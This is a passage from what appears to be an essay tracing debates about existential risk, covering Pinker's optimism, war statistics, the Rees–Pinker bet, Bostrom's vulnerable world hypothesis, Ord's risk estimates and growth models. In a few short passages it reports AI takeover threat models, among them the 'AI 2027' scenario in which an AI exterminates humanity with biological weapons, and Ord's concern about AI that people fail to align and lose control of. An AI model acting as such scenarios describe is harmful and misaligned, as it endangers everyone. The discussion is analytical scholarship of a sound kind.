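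He also showed that daily life had become safer as people became richer. Over the twentieth century, Americans became 96 per cent less likely to die in a car accident, 92 per cent less likely to die in a fire and 95 per cent less likely to die at work. Wealthier people can pay for better roads, smoke alarms and inspectors, and they have more reason to want them. Two earthquakes in 2010 provide a rough comparison. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti, while one that released about 500 times as much energy killed around 500 in Chile, a much richer country with strict building codes. Haiti's was closer to a capital city, but that can't explain most of the difference.

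Engineers learned to make buildings safer by studying ones that had collapsed. Bostrom thought people could not rely on this kind of learning for existential disasters. The trend is therefore weak evidence about a catastrophe with no earlier examples, though it is good evidence about fires and earthquakes.

In an essay adapted from the book, Pinker made a separate argument about extinction. He pointed out that people would face asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars even if they had remained hunter-gatherers. Their ancestors could do nothing about these dangers, but modern people can track asteroids and perhaps deflect them. In that sense, he concluded, technology has made this era "a uniquely safe one". A NASA test in 2022 supported his point about asteroids. The agency crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened the time it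 takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour.

He also rejected the claim that ours is the first civilization able to destroy itself. He noted that most past civilizations perished and, following Deutsch, blamed their lack of knowledge. But when Rome fell, people in China carried on much as before. The warnings he was answering concern a disaster that would leave no one elsewhere to carry on, and ancient history has no examples of that.

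Pinker called climate change and nuclear war real and "nowhere near being solved", but he wanted people to treat them as problems to solve rather than as apocalypses.

### Has war really declined?

The figures on battle deaths continue an argument from Pinker's earlier book, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which traced a decline in many kinds of violence. The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, replied in 2016 that rare, very large wars dominate the history of war too much for it to reveal such a trend. They analysed more than 500 conflicts from the past two thousand years.

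A simplified example illustrates their point. Suppose a war 100 times as deadly as another is only 10 times as rare. If 1,000 wars kill 10,000 people each, about 100 will kill a million each, and 10 will kill 100 million each. The smallest wars kill 10 million people in total, the medium ones 100 million and the largest 1,000 million. The ten largest wars cause about 90% of the deaths, so someone living between two of them will badly underestimate how deadly war is. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that the true average death toll is at least three times the average in the historical record.

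They also found no sign that big wars come at regular intervals or are becoming rarer. Wars that kill at least ten million people have been about a century apart on average, though the gaps vary enormously. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 70 years after 1945 is e^(−0.7), or about 50 per cent, so a peace that long is not surprising.

Other researchers have disagreed about whether the post-war peace shows a real decline in war. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and concluded that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could statistically distinguish it from luck. In 2020 Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård used similar data but looked for the point when the pattern changed, and found that wars became less deadly after about 1965.

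Pinker had answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism in 2012. He said that his book described a decline without promising that it would continue, and that it discussed the heavy tail of war deaths. He also pointed out that much of his evidence was not about war. In western Europe, for example, the homicide rate fell from tens of murders per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1. Taleb's objection doesn't apply to those figures, because no single murder can dominate them.

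In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that data on the most extreme events are so erratic that nobody can calculate the risk of a catastrophe from them. If he is right, nobody can use data on the largest wars to show that this risk has fallen either.

### Who would do it?

Rees had feared that one embittered person might cause a biological catastrophe. Pinker replied that very few people want to kill at random, since otherwise every city would have daily bombings and sabotage, and that even fewer have the necessary skill. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim likewise says that most people "don't want to do terrorism" because "they're busy".

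Suppose one person in a million is willing to cause mass death and one in 100,000 is able to. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both in a world of eight billion is about 0.08, so there is probably no such person. But if technology makes one person in 1,000 able, the expected number rises to eight. Pinker's argument therefore explains why such attacks have been rare much better than it shows that they will stay rare. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2026 that AI could make more people able to carry out such attacks by giving expertise to malicious people of ordinary ability.

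The history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is evidence for both sides. Its leaders wanted mass death and recruited trained scientists, so educated people willing to attempt mass killing exist. Yet the cult's attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s killed nobody. It used a chemical weapon, sarin, in the 1995 Tokyo subway attack that killed 13 people.

### The Rees–Pinker wager

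Rees had offered in 2002 to bet $1,000 that an instance of bioterror or bioerror would kill a million people by 2020, as *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* recounts. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the effect of a terrorist attack. Pinker took up a version of the bet in 2017, for $400. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees would win if one attack or accident caused a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. "Casualties" included people who needed hospital treatment, which made this version easier for Rees to win than the original.

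Pinker argued that an extreme kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened before. He listed an Oregon cult that gave 751 people food poisoning in 1984, the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 and a Soviet anthrax leak that killed 66. But he left out the influenza pandemic of 1977, which by one estimate killed 700,000 people. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many virologists think it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, an accident close to the size specified in the bet had already happened.

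COVID-19 easily passed a million casualties within six months, so the bet depended only on whether people had caused the pandemic. Pinker won if the virus spread naturally from an animal, and Rees won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The two men remained on good terms and discussed the problem together in the New Statesman. *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees and Pinker, 2021) began by praising what biomedicine had done for human health.

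In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. According to Ridley, who thought Rees deserved to win, none had done so by December 2024. Most had taken no position, and one, Public Health England, no longer existed. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) explained that they had borrowed the criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus because the original bet had been too vague to settle. He added that his winning would not resolve the scientific question.

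By that rule Pinker won when 2024 ended, though neither man seems to have announced a formal settlement. Yet both then leaned towards a laboratory origin, which, if correct, means Rees should have won. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted that way, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6.

Scientists still disagree about how the pandemic began, so it can't yet settle the larger argument either. If it began in a laboratory, research on dangerous viruses caused one of the worst disasters in a century. But research also produced the vaccines, which Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 had prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use.

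### The harm done by alarm

Pinker also argued that warnings can do damage. He blamed the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and noted that American leaders had justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq with a nuclear threat that was also imaginary. He thought people have a limited capacity for worry, so warning them about exotic dangers distracts them from climate change and nuclear war. He added that people who expect doom may stop trying to prevent it.

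The missile gap and Iraq are good examples, but in both cases governments feared an enemy. Fear of a shared danger can have a different effect. Alarm about fallout, which Russell and Einstein helped to spread, led to public pressure for the 1963 treaty that ended most above-ground nuclear tests.

To support his claim about despair, Pinker cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. However, Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who published the survey in 2015, reported that 78 per cent of all respondents agreed that people must transform their way of life to create a better future. Only around half agreed with the statement about looking after themselves and those they love. Many people evidently agreed with both, so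 the survey is poor evidence that fear makes people give up.

Torres, who had by then dropped the pen name Verdoux, criticized Pinker's chapter almost sentence by sentence in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Some of the criticisms concern Pinker's use of sources. Pinker had quoted Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Torres wrote to Zencey, who said the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context" and that he did believe in an ecological danger. Pinker also cited pages of his own earlier book for the claim that psychological biases inflate estimates of risk, but Torres found no mention of the biases on those pages.

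Pinker defended himself in 2019 on the website of the biologist Jerry Coyne. He said that he had quoted people accurately and that a writer who quotes someone on one point doesn't have to present everything else they believe. That is generally fair, but a reader of the Zencey quotation would naturally assume that Zencey was mocking people who predict ecological disaster.

Torres's more important objection is that Pinker discussed only the biases that make people exaggerate danger. Other biases, including overconfidence and the observation selection effect, make people underestimate it. Torres also cited Pinker's admission that "very bad things can happen" and argued that this is enough to justify spending modest sums on studying them. Pinker could hardly disagree, since he wanted people to identify threats and find ways to reduce them.

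Torres's appeal to expertise was weaker. At an Oxford conference in 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute informally surveyed participants, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. Torres took this as evidence that Pinker was wrong to call such events highly improbable. But people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to be more worried than average, a bias Bostrom had acknowledged. Most of Torres's corrections also don't undermine Pinker's main arguments. For example, the number of people who want to spread a plague doesn't depend on whether Zencey agrees with Pinker.

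### What failed predictions can show

Pinker's favourite example of a false alarm was the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts warned that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. Pinker anticipated the objection that the repairs had prevented failures, and answered that many countries and small businesses had done nothing and had no problems either.

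That test rightly compares people who prepared with people who didn't, but it is imperfect because the unprepared often depended less on computers or used software that someone else had already fixed. Torres's critique quotes Pinker's source, a New York Times article that called much of the alarm overblown but said there had been "legitimate concerns".

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, from April 2026, extends the list to nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI, and says demand for technological apocalypses exceeds supply. It finds no such popular fear during the Industrial Revolution. Nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that Britain's coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. After the First World War, almost every commentator suddenly feared that new weapons would destroy civilization. The article concludes that these fears spread through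 a common social pattern, but concedes that people should still judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

The dates fit another explanation at least as well. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) argues that such fears are to be expected once science can produce weapons of mass destruction fairly cheaply. People became frightened after 1914 because they had just seen industrial weapons kill millions. Schliesser also doubts that the fear is purely modern, since the ancient Stoics had an astronomy that implied an unstable cosmos and expected catastrophes to end the world repeatedly.

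Some predictions of disaster fail because people act on them. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. The warning was not a false alarm, because in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases, which prevented the worst of the damage. In September 2026 a New York Times editorial cited such successes as a reason for hope and argued that society can restrain a dangerous invention "once it decides to". Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* objected that people first have to recognize the danger, and that this is the hard part.

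Belief in Ehrlich's warnings was not the main reason the famines he predicted for the 1970s did not happen, however. Confident forecasts that fail without having prompted preventive action count against the people who made them. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that if the arms race continued, some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years. He was wrong, and so was anyone who put the risk of nuclear war at 10 per cent a year, because the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one would then have been about 1 in 5,000. At 1 per cent a year the chance would have been 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it would have been 92 per cent. So the long nuclear peace refutes the most extreme pessimists but favours an estimate of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one.

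This reasoning works for nuclear war because many people would probably survive one and could record that the forecast had come true, but nobody could record a correct forecast of extinction. If 50 people had each predicted the end of humanity by a certain date, anyone who later checked would find 50 failures, whether the danger had been imaginary or humanity had been extremely lucky. Those failures are therefore not evidence that the danger was small or that it was real, and someone who warns of extinction still has to give a reason.

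People can still test parts of a warning that don't require anyone to die, such as whether a technology became as powerful as the forecaster expected, whether small accidents happened and whether safeguards failed. A forecaster's past predictions of famines or shortages that never came are also a reason to distrust their judgement about extinction.

Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued over this kind of evidence in 2026. Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates reward clever insults. He repeated that most of the doom scenarios were "preposterous".

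Pinker had previously argued that people wrongly assume an intelligent machine would want to dominate, as some intelligent humans do. He had also found it absurd that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. According to *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, he admitted in his letter that he had underestimated language models and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The second admission weakens his argument about engineers, which depended on them being careful. He now took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wanted independent oversight and careful safety engineering.

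Alexander turned the argument from failed predictions against Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would become much more capable, and each time it did. Anyone could check these forecasts, so their failure is a good reason to discount his views on how far AI will advance. It is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would kill people.

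In November, Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He began with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander had co-written the year before, in which an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. He pointed out that Alexander and his co-authors had called 2027 the most likely year, which was only six weeks away. But the killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030, so humanity could survive 2027 without contradicting it. Pinker also acknowledged that the forecasters' median dates were later. The most likely single year can still have a probability of only, say, 20 per cent.

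## 2019–2020: Bostrom's vulnerable world and Ord's comparison of natural and human-made risk

Deutsch and Pinker trusted people to solve the problems that their own discoveries create. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if a discovery made destruction so easy that nobody could solve the problem in time. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology. Bostrom thought the overall effect of invention had been "overwhelmingly positive", but that people had avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

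Bostrom's main example was nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagined that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. In that case, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed every physics department, but the physicists would have wondered why until some of them worked out the danger.

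In what Bostrom called the optimistic scenario, once cities began to explode, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic scenario, factions would have fought civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build a bomb any more, and the danger would have returned once the survivors' descendants relearned how to make glass and electricity.

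Luck played a part even though physics made atomic bombs hard to build. Nobody knew in 1933 how hard it would be, and physicists would have gone on investigating the atom either way.

### What the hypothesis states

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that will almost certainly devastate civilization, unless the world has first moved far enough away from what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

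- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

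Bostrom defined "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In 2019, 15 per cent was more than 1.1 billion people. That is more than twice the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza together, but still far short of extinction. Bostrom also described a stricter version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but he mostly discussed the weaker one, which a reader can accept and still think extinction very unlikely.

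Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the reverse of the assumption that progress makes the world safer by default. He said it was an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four ways an invention could devastate civilization

In the "easy nukes" case (Type 1), too many people can cause mass destruction. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In 2019 that would have been at least 7,700 people, and if each of them could destroy a city, they wouldn't have to coordinate. A weapon that is harder to make could still devastate civilization if it did more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could release a disease that kills billions, civilization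 would probably last only a few years.

"Safe first strike" (Type 2a) involves governments. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagined a technology that made submarines easy to track, in a world where nobody could detect a missile launch. Only the side that attacked first would survive, so even a government that wanted peace would have a reason to attack.

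In "worse global warming" (Type 2b), many people together devastate civilization, though none of them could do so alone. Bostrom imagined a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the earth by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Each driver would still add almost nothing to the warming and benefit from driving. Bostrom guessed that saving less than 1 per cent of a year's income might tempt half the world's population into a practice that ruins everyone.

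The last type (Type 0) is an accident that well-meaning people cause through bad luck. His example was a physics experiment that converts the earth into strange matter, a danger Leslie had also worried about. Physicists calculate that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed one of the two forms of lithium in it would contribute nothing.

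### Do protective inventions change the odds?

If every draw from the urn carries the same small risk of disaster, disaster becomes almost certain after enough draws. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per draw, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent after 1,000 draws (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and over 99 per cent after 5,000.

But inventions affect one another. A fast way of making vaccines, for example, makes an engineered disease less dangerous. Suppose the first draw carries a 1 per cent risk, ten times as high as before, and each draw reduces the risk of the next by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on. These risks never add up to more than 0.01 / 0.1, or 10 per cent, so a civilization could go on inventing for ever with about a 90 per cent chance of surviving.

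The result depends heavily on how fast the risk shrinks. If each draw reduces it by only a thousandth, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 1 in 23,000. Nobody has measured how quickly protective inventions reduce the danger from later ones, or whether they reduce it at all once we count the new dangers that appear in the meantime.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) developed this objection at length in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, arguing that every black ball probably has an antidote somewhere in the urn and that faster progress shortens the wait for it. Suppose a weapon would appear in 20 years and the defence in 30. If all research went twice as fast, they would appear in 10 and 15 years, so the gap would shrink from ten years to five. If the weapon creates a 5 per cent chance of devastation in each year of the gap, the total risk falls from 40 per cent to 23 per cent.

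This is a good argument for speed when a danger builds up over years and the defence depends mainly on research. It doesn't hold if the weapon does most of its damage in the first week, and it is weaker if the defence also requires treaties, factories or clinical trials, which don't automatically speed up with science.

Bostrom had already accepted that vulnerabilities can close when someone finds an affordable defence. He added that there may be no defence against some weapons, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable. The objection therefore refutes the simplest version of the urn, in which the balls never change, but not the hypothesis itself, which requires only one invention whose defence comes too late.

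The historical record gives some reassurance. Tabarrok counted about 100 million patents and 120 million scientific papers, and estimated that people had drawn more than 500 million balls from Bostrom's urn of possible inventions. If each had carried a 1 in 50 million risk of disaster, the chance of getting this far without one would have been about 1 in 22,000. Observation selection hardly weakens this evidence, because devastation as Bostrom defined it would leave most people alive to record it. But as Tabarrok conceded, the invention that causes a disaster won't be an average one, and most patents are for minor improvements such as better hinges.

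The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early draft of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He doubted that technology is making it easier for small groups to do great damage, and said nobody had shown him a data series with such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. This is a fair challenge to Joy and Rees, who mostly took the trend for granted. It matters less for Bostrom's argument, since a single discovery could create a vulnerability without any earlier trend. Hanson also worried that planning around unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, as "bad cases make bad law".

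Another reply was that people could look into the urn before drawing. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković complained that Bostrom treated invention as essentially random. He wanted researchers to map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that people could find the black balls and leave them there. Bostrom had partly anticipated this by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour. He thought, for instance, that people could already see that they shouldn't develop cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. But whoever draws the map will face Szilard's dilemma, because a good map of the easiest ways to destroy civilization would be very useful to anyone who wanted to destroy it.

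### The case for surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considered four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much more effectively, and governing states. As in 2002, he favoured delaying particularly dangerous technologies but rejected stopping all invention.

Changing motives would reduce the risk only a little. Bostrom estimated that halving the number of willing attackers would remove 5 to 10 per cent of it. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a given black ball. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. That range has six steps, and halving the number of willing attackers covers about 0.3 of a step, so it removes about 5 per cent of the risk. If the range has three steps, it removes about 10 per cent.

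That left policing and global governance. To illustrate extreme policing, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings and flags anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police. If the cost fell to $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone alive in 2019 would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1 per cent of world output. Strong global governance would stop states from attacking one another and would force every state to police its own citizens. Bostrom thought the two together would make it safe to continue scientific research in most kinds of vulnerable world.

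Bostrom doubted that people could wait for a clear danger before acting. A blogger might explain within days how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, while a surveillance system takes years to build and a treaty can take decades. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though he admitted that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism".

Bostrom offered only a pro tanto reason for these powers, meaning one that other considerations might outweigh. He said its strength was roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he did not say whether the world should adopt such powers.

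Tabarrok argued that a global surveillance state would threaten survival as well as liberty. States have come closer than anyone else to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population, and the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's. A global surveillance state would have to crush resistance to stay in power. It would also have reasons to block inventions that might create rivals and to develop the most dangerous weapons for itself. Even if its rulers had the power to solve a problem, they wouldn't necessarily want to. Many governments still subsidize fossil fuels, though they could easily stop.

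Ćirković worried that repression could also create more people who want to destroy civilization. His example was Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional example doesn't show how often this happens. By Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the number of willing attackers would add only 5 to 10 per cent to the risk, so the rulers seem the greater worry.

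Bostrom had already granted much of this. He wrote that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would create a single point of failure, because a bad regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In his notes he accepted that either remedy could in theory make the world more vulnerable, and he imagined rulers whose automated police and robot workers would let them kill much of their own population. He proposed safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system. But he didn't grant that the dangers outweigh the benefits, and he thought some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

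His low threshold for devastation makes that trade look better than it is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a black ball this century and surveillance would prevent 80 per cent of such disasters, reducing the risk by 8 percentage points. Surveillance might still seem worthwhile if it also created a 4 per cent chance of permanent global tyranny. But humanity could recover from most disasters that kill 15 per cent of people, whereas a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's 2002 definition. If only one black ball in ten would cause an existential catastrophe, surveillance would prevent 0.8 percentage points of existential risk but add 4. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument requires either more destructive black balls or a very trustworthy government.

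The two men disagreed much less on immediate policy. Bostrom suggested starting with background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that not everyone could buy a DNA-making machine. Tabarrok accepted that moderate oversight of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk.

### Ord's one in six

Bostrom didn't say how likely a black ball was. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how likely the main dangers were in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#72*), he agreed with the astronomer Carl Sagan that humanity had grown powerful without growing correspondingly wise. He didn't want people to give up advanced technology, but he thought their new power gave them new responsibilities. He said that human power has grown exponentially by many measures,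 but that wisdom and the quality of institutions have done so by few. Like Korzybski, who had made much the same claim in 1921, Ord had no unit for measuring wisdom.

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. These are the main estimates in *The Precipice*:

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next century |
| --- | --- |
| All natural risks, mostly supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
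| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that people fail to align with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord listed pandemics separately from the other natural risks because modern life has changed how dangerous they are. It has spread people across the world, but it has also given them antibiotics and quarantine.

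If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 40 per cent chance of surviving five centuries and a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten. Ord therefore expected people either to reduce the risk within a few centuries or to succumb to it. Sagan had called this period of danger the "time of perils".

### What survival shows about natural risk

The estimate for natural risk has much better support than the others. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. This reasoning covers even undiscovered natural dangers, provided that natural risk hasn't been rising.

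Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall worked out the bounds more carefully in 2019. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, or about 1 in 870 per century, it would have a 10 per cent chance, so the true risk is probably below that too. The genus *Homo* has lasted roughly ten times as long as our own species, which lowers the probable limit to about 1 in 8,700 per century.

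In the fossil record, a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, the same as Ord's figure. Humans live in more places and eat more kinds of food than most mammals, so their natural risk may be lower.

Bostrom had argued in 2004 that survivors can't learn much from their own survival. That objection is weaker here, because people could have wondered about extinction long before their species was 200,000 years old. If natural disasters usually wiped out species like ours within 10,000 years, we should expect to find ourselves in a young species. The objection would be stronger if a species needed about 200,000 years before any of its members could wonder about extinction. Other mammals' fossils mostly avoid this problem, since we could study them however long their species had lasted. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues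 concluded that survivorship bias was unlikely to affect their bounds.

The bound limits how much safer progress can make humanity by removing natural dangers. Pinker called this era uniquely safe partly because people can now track asteroids and might deflect one. But removing every natural risk would reduce the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 10,000 per century. One new technology with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in a century would add ten times as much risk as that would remove. Ord estimates the total human-made risk at about 1,700 times the natural risk.

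Natural risk matters more over very long periods. At 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance of extinction within a million years is 63 per cent, so Deutsch was right that a species that never learns to protect itself will probably die out. But at that rate people have plenty of time to learn. Delaying asteroid defences and similar protections by a whole century would add about 1 in 10,000 to the chance of extinction, though delaying medicine would cause many deaths in the meantime.

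### How well founded are the human-made estimates?

No comparable record exists for human-made risks. Nuclear weapons had existed for only 75 years when *The Precipice* appeared. Even if they had posed a 50 per cent risk of extinction per century, humanity would have had a 59 per cent chance of surviving that long, so its survival is only weak evidence that the risk was lower.

Ord had to rely on judgement instead. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate for AI came from two guesses: a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of their future. Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk in the table gives a total risk of about 18 per cent, close to one in six. Replacing the 20 per cent with 2 per cent would lower the total to just under 10 per cent. Unforeseen risks contribute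 about 3 percentage points, and nobody can check that estimate because the dangers haven't been identified.

Ord's reasoning about disease gives a good reason to fear engineered pandemics more than natural ones, but it doesn't show that they are 300 times as dangerous. Natural selection favours viruses that spread, and killing the host is often a disadvantage, whereas a person designing a weapon may want it to kill as many people as possible.

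Ord asked readers to treat his numbers as orders of magnitude rather than precise probabilities. If the true total risk were ten times lower, at 1 in 60, it would still be over 160 times the natural risk. His main conclusion, that people are now a greater danger to themselves than nature is, could therefore hold even if his estimates were very wrong.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reviewed what had changed for four of the largest risks. He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen because people had moved away from the worst path for emissions and because scientists had narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Only the change in emissions made anyone safer. The narrower estimate showed that the danger had been smaller all along, so a lower estimate of risk doesn't always mean the world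 has become less dangerous.

Ord thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the likelihood of a new arms race and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. These changes matter a great deal for the chance of nuclear war, but even if they had tripled the existential risk from it, the total in his table would have risen by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Ord saw both encouraging and worrying developments in pandemic risk. Researchers had produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, and he was excited about cleaner indoor air and sequencing methods that can detect an unknown virus, because both help defenders without helping attackers. But Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models might help more people make biological weapons.

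AI had changed more than any of the other risks. *The Precipice* had focused on systems that learn to pursue a goal and outmanoeuvre anyone who opposes them, like the game-playing programs of the late 2010s. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which had learned much about human values from human writing. Ord thought the remaining problem was to make them care about those values. He found it reassuring that such models weren't inherently agents, though he expected people to build agents out of them, as companies have since done. He was more worried that a race between a few laboratories had become a race between the largest companies in the world, which gave all of them a reason to cut corners on safety.

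## Since 2016: Economic models of whether growth raises or lowers existential risk

Several economists have built models to work out whether faster growth would help humanity survive the time of perils that Ord described. They measure danger by the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard over a period adds up to X, the chance of surviving that period is e^(−X). A hazard of 0.2 per cent a year for 100 years adds up to 0.2, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent.

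A civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if X, its cumulative hazard, stays finite over an unlimited future. As with the draws from Bostrom's urn, the hazard must therefore fall towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

### Safety as a luxury

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argued in *Life and Growth* (2016) that people might choose more safety as their economy grows. As they get richer, each extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, but they still have to be alive to enjoy any of it, so safety becomes worth more compared with further consumption.

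The strength of this effect depends on a number economists call gamma (γ), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Suppose people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. If their consumption doubles, that multiple rises to 13 if γ is 2, but only to 6.7 if γ is 1. If γ is 0.5, it falls to 4.8, so people value safety less relative to consumption as they get richer.

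If γ is 2, a society in this position would permanently give up 5.7 per cent of its consumption to remove a single 1 per cent chance of extinction, and a society ten times as rich would give up 41 per cent.

Some evidence fits this picture. Matt Clancy, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, reviews it in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), a report on whether faster science is desirable. He cites Jones's finding that health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending, and notes that the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. This is good evidence that richer people want more safety, but weaker evidence that they will pay to prevent extinction, because someone who buys medical care gets most of the benefit, while someone who pays to prevent a pandemic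 shares the benefit with everybody.

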